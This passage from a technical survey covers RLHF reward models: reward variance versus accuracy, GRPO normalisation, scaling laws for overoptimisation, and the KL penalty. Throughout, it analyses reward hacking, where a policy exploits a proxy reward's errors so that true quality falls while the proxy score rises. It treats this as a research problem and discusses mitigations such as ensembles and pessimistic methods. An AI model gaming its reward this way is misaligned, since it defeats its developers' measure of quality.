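Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* It starts from the policy gradient, the direction in which training changes the policy's parameters. Suppose for simplicity that there is no KL penalty and that the policy has one adjustable number, a logit $\theta_i$, for each answer. Its probabilities $\pi_i$ are proportional to $e^{\theta_i}$. If the reward model gives answer $i$ a score of $r_i$ and the policy's average score is $\bar r$, then

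$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial \theta_i} = \pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

This is small for a rare answer because $\pi_i$ is small. It is also small for a common answer whose score is close to the average. So if the policy's usual answers all get similar scores, nothing moves much. In fact, since $\pi_i^2 \le \pi_i$,

$$\sum_i \pi_i^2 (r_i-\bar r)^2 \;\le\; \sum_i \pi_i (r_i-\bar r)^2,$$

which means that the length of the gradient cannot exceed the standard deviation of the scores. The right side is the *reward variance*, which depends on the policy as well as the reward model.

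Razin and colleagues prove that when reward variance is low, the gradient starts small and cannot grow quickly, because the higher derivatives are small too. Their theorem covers language models that produce one token at a time. If $V$ is the average reward variance over the training prompts, the time needed to raise expected reward by a given amount is at least a constant times $V^{-1/3}$. This applies to true quality as well as to the proxy, because the policy hardly changes. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the bound only tenfold, and its constant shrinks with the square of the maximum answer length. The bound therefore gives a reason to expect slow training but is too loose to predict how long a real run will take.

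Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so even a perfectly accurate reward model can give scores that are arbitrarily close together. Suppose a prompt has three equally likely answers with true qualities of 1, 0.5 and 0. Reward model A orders them correctly but gives them almost the same score. Reward model B reverses the order of the lower two.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for the three answers | 0.02, 0.01, 0 | 1, 0, 0.1 |
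| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Reward variance | 0.00007 | 0.20 |
| Gradient on the best answer's logit | 0.003 | 0.21 |
| Initial rate of increase in true quality | 0.001 | 0.05 |

True quality initially rises 45 times as fast under B. Razin and colleagues prove a much more extreme version of this for policies with a separate logit for each answer. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes progress arbitrarily slow, and an inaccurate one, wrong on nearly every pair of answers, that makes progress fast. The inaccurate model works because it correctly scores one good answer far above all the others, which matters most for training.

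Which reward model is better can also depend on the policy. Suppose the scores stay the same, but the policy gives the best answer only 0.1% of the time and splits the rest equally between the other two. B's high score for the best answer then has almost no effect. B mainly moves probability from the middle answer to the worst one, so true quality falls, while under A it rises slowly. Malik and colleagues' mismatched reward models may have failed in a similar way, by scoring the policy's usual answers too similarly or in the wrong order. Measuring variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers would show which.

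Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so none of this applies to it. Razin and colleagues prove that perfect accuracy is always best for best-of-N. In the example with three equally likely answers, best-of-2 has an average true quality of 0.72 with A and 0.61 with B. This explains why an accuracy benchmark can predict best-of-N results well but PPO results poorly.

### How well variance predicts results

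Razin and colleagues tested the theory using a large reward model in place of human raters. Its score, the *gold reward*, stands in for true quality. They trained five proxy reward models, varying the share of training comparisons that were between answers from the starting policy from 0% to 100%. For a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, going from 0% to 100% raised reward variance from 0.31 to 0.63. Accuracy rose from 59% to 66% on the policy's own answers but fell from 76% to 63% on answers from other models.

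They added a sixth reward model by dividing the gold reward's scores by a thousand on half of the prompts. This kept the order of the answers to each prompt, so the model was perfectly accurate, but its variance was only 0.11. Gold reward rose significantly more slowly with this model than with less accurate ones. Even the unaltered gold reward, with a variance of 0.26, did worse than one of the proxies in the first couple of epochs.

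The table gives the correlation, across the six reward models, between each property and the gain after one epoch. The combined measure averages variance and accuracy.

| Starting policy | Variance and proxy gain | Variance and gold gain | Combined measure and gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold reward | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
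| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on the reward models' data | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Variance predicts the proxy gain well, probably in part because a reward model that spreads its scores more widely leaves more points to gain. The correlations with gold gain matter more but are much weaker. With only six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and the correlation between variance alone and gold gain does so for one policy out of four.

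The experiment also does little to separate the effect of variance from that of accuracy. The five trained reward models for the 2.8B policy rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's own answers. The evidence that variance has an independent effect therefore comes mostly from the two perfectly accurate rewards, one of which the researchers deliberately altered.

Further runs with four public reward models allow comparisons at equal accuracy, but the results conflict on whether higher variance helps. For a Llama policy with one billion parameters, two of the reward models were equally accurate on the policy's answers (73.7%). The one with higher variance (0.60 against 0.56) gave the larger gold gain, 0.32 against 0.28, even though its score on the original RewardBench was 16 points lower. For Pythia-1B, another two tied at 70.0%, but the one with lower variance gave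 the larger gold gain, 0.18 against 0.15. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest proxy gain for all six policies, but it never produced the largest gold gain.

### Rescaling the scores

Many training algorithms rescale the scores, which could remove the disadvantage of low variance. GRPO, a relative of PPO, samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts their mean score and divides by their standard deviation. In the example with three equally likely answers, this makes the two gradients equally long. True quality initially rises at a rate of 0.136 under A and 0.111 under B, so it now rises faster under the perfectly accurate model. When all answers are equally likely, the initial rate after this division is proportional to the correlation between the scores and true quality, regardless of the scores' variance. This correlation is 1 for A and 0.82 for B.

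That calculation assumes scores free of random error. If both models' scores instead contained random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, the errors would make up 60% of the total variance of A's scores but only 0.05% of B's. Dividing by the standard deviation would magnify A's errors along with its real differences, and the policy would learn mostly from noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning for agents, derives the same effect in general form. If everything else stays fixed, halving a prompt's reward variance doubles the lower bound on the error of GRPO's gradient estimate.

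*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested this directly with a Bradley-Terry-style reward model. Removing the division by the standard deviation improved both the quality and the variety of the answers. The division made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues for the division when rewards only mark answers right or wrong, where it works like a step size that adapts to each question. That argument does not carry over directly to learned reward models, whose small score differences may be mostly error.

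GRPO divides each prompt's centered rewards by their standard deviation, which cancels much of the benefit claimed for high-variance prompts. *MMR1* (2025), a paper on mathematical problems with images, argues that these prompts still guarantee larger gains because the division only changes the constants in the bound, but the divisor differs between prompts. Low variance can still do harm under GRPO, mainly through noise.

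Razin and colleagues normalised differently in their main experiments, dividing each reward model's scores by their standard deviation across 5,000 answers to 500 prompts. A reward variance of 0.63 then means that about 63% of the variation in scores is between answers to the same prompt, and the rest is between prompts. Bradley-Terry training does not determine the differences between prompts, so a reward model could have a low reward variance partly because of arbitrary offsets between prompts.

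In a further experiment with Pythia-1B, they instead divided each model's rewards by the square root of its average variance within prompts, which made this average the same for all the reward models. The original variances still had a correlation of 0.94 with proxy gain, but only 0.28 with gold gain. The theorem cannot explain the remaining correlation with proxy gain, because its bound uses only the average variance. The altered gold reward may account for some of it, because half of its prompts give almost no signal however the reward as a whole is scaled. Under GRPO, Razin and colleagues tested only the public reward models, and gold gain did not rise steadily with variance for any of the three policies.

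### Longer training

All these correlations come from early in training. Razin and colleagues trained for six epochs but calculated the correlations after the first, when the policy had seen half of the prompts once. When they trained on a proxy for long enough, gold reward levelled off sooner than when they trained on the gold reward directly, and sometimes fell. Policies trained with accurate reward models also usually reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy. So variance seems to affect mainly how fast a policy improves at first, while accuracy seems to affect mainly how far it can improve.

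The plateau in Malik and colleagues' PPO results is loosely consistent with this account. They kept the best checkpoint, which gives policies trained with slower reward models time to catch up. The plateau was also close to the result of DPO on the same preference data, so it may reflect the limit of what this policy could learn from those data. Neither possibility explains why the mismatched reward models did so badly.

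Low variance can still matter at the end of training if the KL penalty stays fixed. With β = 0.05, the value used in both sets of experiments, the optimal policy for A's scores gives the best answer only 40% of the time, and its average true quality is 0.57. The optimal policy for B's scores almost always gives the best answer. Lowering β a hundredfold for A would remove the difference.

### Returns to scale

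A larger reward model is usually more accurate, but the gains for the policy are modest. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained more than 20 models from the GLM family, with reward models and policies of 9 to 200 billion parameters. Much of their evidence comes from mathematics and coding, and their reward models learned from labels of correct answers as well as preferences, so the results do not describe training on preferences alone.

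PPO with a 9B reward model and four sampled answers per prompt raised a 9B policy's average on five tests from 50.7 to 52.3. Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 48.2 to 51.4, while its score on GSM8K, which has easier problems, stayed at about 85. A larger reward model improved the trained policy, but much less than it improved best-of-N. Sampling four answers per prompt gave most of the benefit of sampling more. Performance improved mainly early in training, and more data added little after that, even though the training reward kept rising.

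Hou and colleagues divided each prompt's scores by their standard deviation, so small gradients caused only by closely spaced scores cannot explain why PPO lagged behind best-of-N. They suggest that errors in the reward model or limitations of current training algorithms may be the cause, but their experiments do not determine which.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found a clearer advantage for larger reward models when it compared several sizes for training a 7B policy. The largest gave the best style-corrected scores on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended answers. The policy trained with the 7B reward model scored considerably higher without the style correction, apparently because that reward model encouraged longer answers. Training with the 72B reward model gave about 3% higher accuracy than the 7B one on AIME25, a mathematics competition, but the choice of reward model changed coding results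 by less than 1%. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores did not always produce policies with higher ArenaHard scores.

Hou and colleagues also found that larger policies gained less from a reward model of fixed size. One possible reason is lower reward variance, since the reward model may give a stronger policy's answers more similar scores. Some of Razin and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Under all four public reward models, a Llama policy with three billion parameters had lower reward variance and a smaller gold gain than one with a billion. But a stronger policy also has less room to improve, and these comparisons cannot separate that from the effect of variance.

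## Why does true quality rise and then fall as the learned reward is optimised?

When developers optimise a learned reward for long enough, true quality often stops improving and then declines, while the learned reward keeps rising. Theory explains the initial rise fairly well and suggests several mechanisms that could cause the decline, but none of them predicts the particular curve found in experiments.

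### Measuring the curve with a simulated rater

Tracking true quality throughout optimisation would take very many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the answer with the higher score was always marked as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO, and recorded the gold model's score, scaled to have a variance of 1 and an average of 0 for the starting policy.

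With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

The constants α and β take different values in the two formulas, and this β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. Roughly, α measures how fast quality rises at first, and β measures how strongly overoptimisation reduces it.

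The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, where $d^2 = 6.25$ nats, or about 1,400 samples. The gain at that point is $2.5 \times (1 - 0.5) = 1.25$.

| N | KL (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
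| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The curve is very flat near the top. Going from 100 samples to 1,400 adds 0.07, and going on to 60,000 loses 0.09.

The PPO curve peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, which makes the peak much more sensitive to β. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at about 20 nats, with a gain of 1.8. Lowering β to 0.3 moves the peak to 106 nats and raises the gain to 3.1. In the experiments, the same α fitted proxy reward models of all sizes, while β fell smoothly as the models grew, so larger ones allowed much more optimisation before true quality declined.

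Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying alternatives rather than deriving them from a theory. They chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. They could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

More comparisons also helped, though less regularly than larger proxy reward models did. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance at predicting the gold rater's choices. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score, but training four times on the same comparisons did not. Weak evidence suggested that proxies with equal loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, whether they reach that loss by being larger or by training on more data.

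A six-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher score. The gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. This is surprising because one might expect a more capable policy to exploit the proxy sooner, but the comparison covers only two sizes.

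PPO moved much further from the initial policy, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-N did for the same improvement. KL is therefore a poor way to compare how hard different methods optimise, because a policy can move a long way in directions unrelated to reward. The two methods looked more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score, and PPO reached a somewhat higher gold score. A KL penalty had much the same effect on gold score as stopping early.

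The main weakness of this design is that a gold reward model stands in for human raters. The proxies have the same architecture as the gold model and probably share some of its errors, and those errors count as quality in the experiment. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used a similar set-up and found that a policy optimised far enough could exploit the large reward model too. The measured decline may therefore be smaller than the one people would see.

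### The same pattern in other kinds of training

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it overoptimises too. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same difference of log probability ratios. They ran each method with seven penalty weights to produce a range of KL divergences. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the data set.

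Under all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. With weak penalties, models did best only a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data, so the decline does not require repeated training on the same comparisons. The smallest model overoptimised most. IPO overoptimised least of the three methods, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline.

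Gao and colleagues' PPO formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-N curve, fitted about as well as the PPO formula. These data therefore confirm the rise and fall but do not determine the curve's exact shape.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that many different policies can fit a finite set of comparisons equally well. Suppose the reference model gives answers A, B and C equal probability, and the data contain two comparisons of A with B, each answer winning once. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy gives A and B equal probability. A policy that gives each of them 50% minimises the loss, but so does one that gives each 0.1% and puts the remaining 99.8% on C, which no rater has judged. In a small simulation with a single comparison, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability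 to sequences not in the data.

More recent work finds a large decline when the reward comes from a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its judgement. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) covers full policy training with policies and judges of four billion parameters. It measures quality with a gold Elo rating, calculated from pairwise contests. With a trained judge that reasoned before giving its verdict, the policy's rating peaked at 803 but fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the policy at its peak would win about 85% of contests against the step-460 policy.

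At step 460, a policy trained with the off-the-shelf version of the same judge was ahead, with a rating of 542, although its peak had been lower. When judges gave only a verdict, the policy that used the trained judge stayed ahead throughout and peaked at 961. Training a judge can therefore raise a policy's peak quality without making it safe to optimise against that judge for longer.

Human ratings are harder to collect on this scale. Rafailov and colleagues cite user studies by Yann Dubois and colleagues as evidence that the effect also appears with human raters, but the detailed curves come from models acting as judges.

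### Why quality rises with the square root of KL

The rise has a short derivation, which starts from the solution of the KL-penalised objective. That solution implies that for any reward $r$, any policy $\pi$ and any positive number $b$ used as the penalty weight,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - b\,\mathrm{KL} \;\le\; b\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r/b}\big].$$

Now let $r$ be the true reward, and suppose that it has a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the reference model's answers. The right side then equals $\mu + \sigma^2/2b$, so

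$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mu \;\le\; b\,\mathrm{KL} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2b}.$$

This is true for every $b$, and the right side is smallest when $b = \sigma/\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. Substituting that value gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mu \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

No policy can exceed this ceiling, regardless of its training method or reward model. Best-of-N with a perfect reward model comes close. With 1,000 samples, the KL is 5.9 nats and the expected gain is 3.24σ, compared with a ceiling of 3.44σ. An imperfect proxy does much worse. In the earlier example, the gain peaked at 1.25, while the ceiling at that KL (6.25 nats) is 3.54 if σ = 1.

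The ceiling is linear in $d$, like the first term of the best-of-N formula. Gao and colleagues suspected that their PPO formula fails near the origin, where its slope is infinite, and the ceiling confirms this. With α = 1, β = 0.4 and σ = 1, the PPO formula exceeds the ceiling whenever $d$ is below about 0.35.

Real rewards are only roughly normal. On four prompts that Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias examined, the gold scores were skewed towards low values. One would still expect the square-root shape from any efficient method applied to roughly bell-shaped rewards. But the ceiling never decreases, so it cannot explain why quality falls.

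### How much more data helps

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the number of comparisons to this picture. In their model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed gold reward, and each answer suits a given prompt with probability $p$. Nobody knows anything about the rewards except what $M$ comparisons reveal. Any policy with a KL budget of $K$ then gains at most

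$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The part with $K$ is the ceiling derived above. The part with $M$ follows from counting the answers in the data. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. Choosing an answer outside the data gains nothing on average, because the data contain no information about it. At best, the policy picks the highest-reward answer in the data, and the largest of $n$ normal rewards is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean.

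To show that a gain of this order is possible, Aouad and colleagues take about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and compare each with every other. This gives their full ranking, which a policy can use to gain a constant times $\sigma\sqrt{\min\{K, \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$. Since $\log\sqrt{M}$ is half of $\log M$, the guaranteed gain and the ceiling differ by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ when both budgets are large. A similar result holds if raters choose with Bradley-Terry noise.

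The ceiling therefore rises very slowly with more comparisons in this model. If every answer suits every prompt ($p$ = 1), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by 37%, from 3.77σ to 5.16σ.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold rater. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and evaluated them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached, then fitted a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ to those peaks. For the smallest proxy without label noise, this line explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for a line in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a line in $M$.

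A line in $\log M$ fit almost as well as one in $\sqrt{\log M}$, with an R² of 0.990. When the labels were noisy, it fit slightly better for this proxy (0.954 against 0.951). The two functions are nearly indistinguishable over the range tested, because they differ by only about 4% of their total rise when rescaled to match at both ends. For the two larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ did fit better by a statistically significant margin when the labels had no noise. So the experiment is good evidence that returns to data diminish sharply, but much weaker evidence for the exact formula.

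They also didn't train a policy. Besides using best-of-N, they reweighted the sampled answers by the exponential of the proxy score, which approximates the optimal policy under a KL penalty. PPO might behave differently, since it can reach answers that the reference model would almost never produce in 8,192 attempts.

More basically, the theorem implies that a policy gains nothing from answers that appear in no comparison. But the experiment used new test prompts, and choosing among their answers produced large gains even though none of those answers had been compared. Those gains must come from the reward model's ability to generalise. The quantity $p$ is only a rough stand-in for this ability, and the theorem does not explain how a network learns from one prompt what makes an answer good on another. The fit therefore supports the formula but does not test the argument behind it.

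The theorem doesn't predict overoptimisation either. In the construction that attains the gain, the proxy score of each answer is its *posterior mean*, the average gold reward one should expect given all the comparisons. For any policy based on those comparisons, expected gold reward then equals expected proxy reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{comparisons}]\big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r].$$

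Raising the proxy must raise the gold reward by the same amount. Increasing the KL budget far beyond $\log M$ brings little or no further gain but does no harm. Aouad and colleagues say that a budget growing faster than $\log(pM)$ risks overoptimisation, but in their model the gain levels off.

Real reward models are fitted by maximum likelihood rather than by computing posterior means. Suppose an answer has won its only comparison, against another answer that nobody had judged before. If the rater makes no mistakes, the winner's posterior mean is only 0.56σ above average, because one win is little evidence. Maximum-likelihood fitting gives that answer the highest score the model permits, so raising the proxy need not raise the gold reward. Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic policy avoids this overrating.

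### Three ways to get a decline

Random error in the proxy is not enough to make quality fall. Suppose that the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Gao and colleagues point out that each extra point of proxy reward then brings, on average, an extra

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points of gold reward. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. Gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never declines. Errors with heavier tails can behave differently. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

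Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give a geometric explanation that does not depend on unfamiliar answers. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward increases fastest in a fixed direction. If the directions for the true and proxy rewards are roughly similar, moving in the proxy's direction at first increases both. When the policy reaches a face, it has to move along that face instead, which may reduce the true reward.

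True quality can rise and then fall even with a single prompt and three possible answers. Suppose answers A, B and C have proxy scores of 1, 0.9 and 0 and true rewards of 0.3, 1 and 0. The policy starts with equal probabilities and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy score fastest.

| Stage | Probabilities of A, B, C | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
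| C reaches zero | 0.53, 0.47, 0 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| End | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

At first, the policy improves by dropping the bad answer, C. Once C is gone, the policy can raise the proxy reward only by replacing B with A, which is worse. True reward falls below its starting point over the last 13% of the proxy gain. The optimal policies follow a similar course as the KL penalty weakens, with true reward peaking at 0.58.

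Karwowski and colleagues found a decline in true reward in 19.3% of their experiments on small decision problems such as grids and trees. They also proved that stopping early can always prevent this decline if a limit on the angle between the true and proxy rewards is known. Their rule is to stop when further movement raises the proxy too slowly. In the example, with an angle of 48 degrees, the policy would stop just as C reached zero. But the rule has to work for every true reward within the given angle, so it often stops too soon. On average it lost between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward, depending on the problem. These experiments did not use language models, and nobody knows the angle for a real reward model.

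Rare answers that the reward model scores far too highly can produce a steeper decline. Suppose a reward model is exactly right on 99.9% of the reference model's answers, and the true rewards of those answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other 0.1% are worthless, but the reward model gives them the top score of 1. It would still rank 99.8% of random pairs correctly, so it would score very well on an accuracy benchmark.

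| N | Chance of drawing a worthless answer | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.00 | 0.37 |

Best-of-N picks a worthless answer whenever it draws one. Drawing a few samples mostly helps, because they are likely to include a very good answer and unlikely to include a worthless one. With 1,000 samples, the result is worse than taking one answer at random.

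Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general bound with the same two effects. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the proxy's mean squared error on the reference model's answers, and let $R$ be the largest possible reward. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the average, over a good policy's answers, of how many times more likely that policy makes them than the reference model does. Ignoring constants, best-of-N falls short of the good policy by at most

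$$\frac{R\,C\log(R/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2},$$

provided that N is large enough compared with $C$. The first term shrinks as N grows, because more samples make it likelier that one of them is good. The second grows because best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely as it was, including answers on which the proxy is wrong. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then limits the average error on the chosen answers to $\sqrt{N}\varepsilon$.

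Huang and colleagues also constructed problems in which best-of-N loses about this much, even when the reference model covers good answers well. They propose a pessimistic alternative, which weights each answer by how far its proxy score exceeds a threshold and limits how much more likely any answer can become than it was under the reference model. In the example with worthless answers, a suitable limit of ten times keeps their probability to about 1%. Average true reward is then about 0.92 and does not decline as more samples are drawn.

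On GSM8K, where a check against the correct solution replaces the gold rater, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, while the pessimistic method did not show this decline. So the rise and fall also appears when true quality is measured by correctness instead of by another model, although correct arithmetic is a much simpler goal than satisfying people's preferences in open-ended answers.

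Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking in terms of a correlation that breaks down. A proxy is reasonable if its correlation $\rho$ with the true reward is positive on the starting policy's answers. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leaves true reward lower than it was at the start. With both rewards measured in standard deviations, they prove for answers to prompts that

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

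Here $\chi^2$ is another measure of distance from the starting policy, equal to Huang and colleagues' coverage coefficient for the trained policy minus one. The proof splits the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a policy at distance $\chi^2$ can raise the average of the remainder by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times its standard deviation. Any further gain in the proxy must come from an increase in the true reward.

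For example, suppose the true and proxy rewards have a correlation of 0.8 and best-of-N is applied to normally distributed scores. The theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.44 for N = 4 and 0.19 for N = 16, but allows a loss of up to 2.1 for N = 100. If the two rewards are jointly normal, the actual gains keep rising, from 0.82 to 1.41 to 2.01. The theorem therefore shows when true reward could decline, but not that it will.

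Laidlaw and colleagues observed a decline in RLHF, using a large reward model as a stand-in for true quality. Training without a penalty lowered the score from the starting policy's 16.37 to 9.16. With the best penalty weights, a KL penalty gave 16.81 and a $\chi^2$ penalty gave 16.94. This difference of 0.13 is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.27 across runs under the KL penalty.

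None of these accounts yields Gao and colleagues' formulas. Going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 multiplies Huang and colleagues' error term by 7.7, while the term $\beta d^2$ in the fitted curve grows only 1.7-fold. The two results are consistent, because a bound only limits the loss, but real reward models evidently fail much more gradually than the worst case. One possible reason is that the frequency of badly overrated answers varies between prompts. If it ranged from one in ten to one in a million, evenly on a logarithmic scale, the chance of drawing such an answer in $N$ samples would grow roughly in proportion to $\log N$, and average quality would decline slowly. This is a guess, but counting such answers on many prompts could test it.

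The same data could help distinguish the geometric explanation from the coverage explanation. If rare, overrated answers cause the decline, as the coverage explanation holds, the answers that dominate after the peak should have had very low probability under the reference model. If the geometric explanation is right, many of them should already have been common under that model.

### Ensembles and fresh comparisons

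If one reward model overrates an answer, another trained separately may not. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine the scores of several reward models during training: take the mean, take the lowest score, or subtract a penalty from the mean when the models disagree. The mean offers the least protection. Suppose good answers score between 0 and 1. If four models correctly give a worthless answer 0 and a fifth gives it 10, the mean is 2, which is higher than the score of any good answer. The lowest score is 0, so a single accurate model is enough to stop the policy from exploiting the others.

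An ensemble of reward models helps only if its members make different mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that optimising against one reward model can fail to improve the score from another trained on the same data, so some errors differ. Ensembles whose members were pretrained with different random seeds generalised better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat single reward models. Even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate overoptimisation, because all their members made similar errors on some kinds of answer and the policy exploited those errors.

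Pretraining each ensemble member separately also takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews alternatives that need less, such as ensembles whose members share most of one network and single models made by averaging the weights of several. However, members that share most of a network seem likely to have more errors in common.

Developers can also collect new comparisons of the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their PPO formula to estimate the effect, assuming that α and β stayed the same in every round and the distances $d$ added up. Under these assumptions, splitting a total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds would raise the final gold reward by $\beta d\log k$. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak gain from one round would be 1.8. Splitting the same total distance into two rounds would raise the gain to 3.0, and four rounds would raise it to 4.3.

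They did not test this prediction, and the formula must fail when the rounds become very short. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes later work in which retraining slowed overoptimisation, but with smaller gains in each successive round. A logarithm in $k$ would also give diminishing gains. Retraining leaves the α term unchanged, so on this account it does not reduce the part of the gap between proxy and gold reward that comes from random error.

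## What does the KL penalty do?

Developers use the KL penalty mainly to prevent overoptimisation. In experiments it has worked much like stopping training early. It limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, but it does not clearly improve answers at a given distance. It cannot protect against every kind of reward error, and the usual GRPO implementation does not follow the gradient of the penalty in the standard objective.

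### The penalty as Bayesian updating

Korbak and colleagues, in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), derive the penalty by treating training as an update of beliefs. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the likelihood of the evidence if that possibility is true. The optimal policy has the same form, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, up to a normalising constant. The reference model is the prior, the evidence is that the answer is good, and $e^{r/\beta}$ is the likelihood of that evidence. Maximising the objective means minimising the policy's KL divergence from this posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that the proof is the same as the standard justification of variational inference, a method for approximating Bayesian updates.

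This reading gives β a concrete meaning when the Bradley-Terry model holds. The update multiplies the odds of one answer over another by $e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$, and raters prefer the first answer with odds $e^{r_1-r_2}$. If they prefer it 73% of the time, those odds are 2.7 to 1. With β = 1, training multiplies the policy's odds by 2.7, as if one rater had chosen the first answer. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 2.7 to the tenth power, or about 21,000, as if ten independent raters had all chosen it.

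*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) argues that this picture explains where the penalty comes from. The picture does explain the penalty's form, but it is an identity, so it predicts nothing the objective did not already imply, and it does not determine what β should be. It also takes the reward as given. The prior covers possible answers but not possible rewards, so the update does not account for uncertainty about the reward model.

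### Staying where the reward model is accurate

The more practical argument is that a policy close to the reference model will mostly give answers that the reward model can judge. In the earlier example, one answer in 1,000 was worthless but got the top score. With β = 0.03, the optimal policy gives a worthless answer 3% of the time, and its average true reward is 0.94. With β = 0.001, it gives a worthless answer half the time, and the average falls to 0.50.

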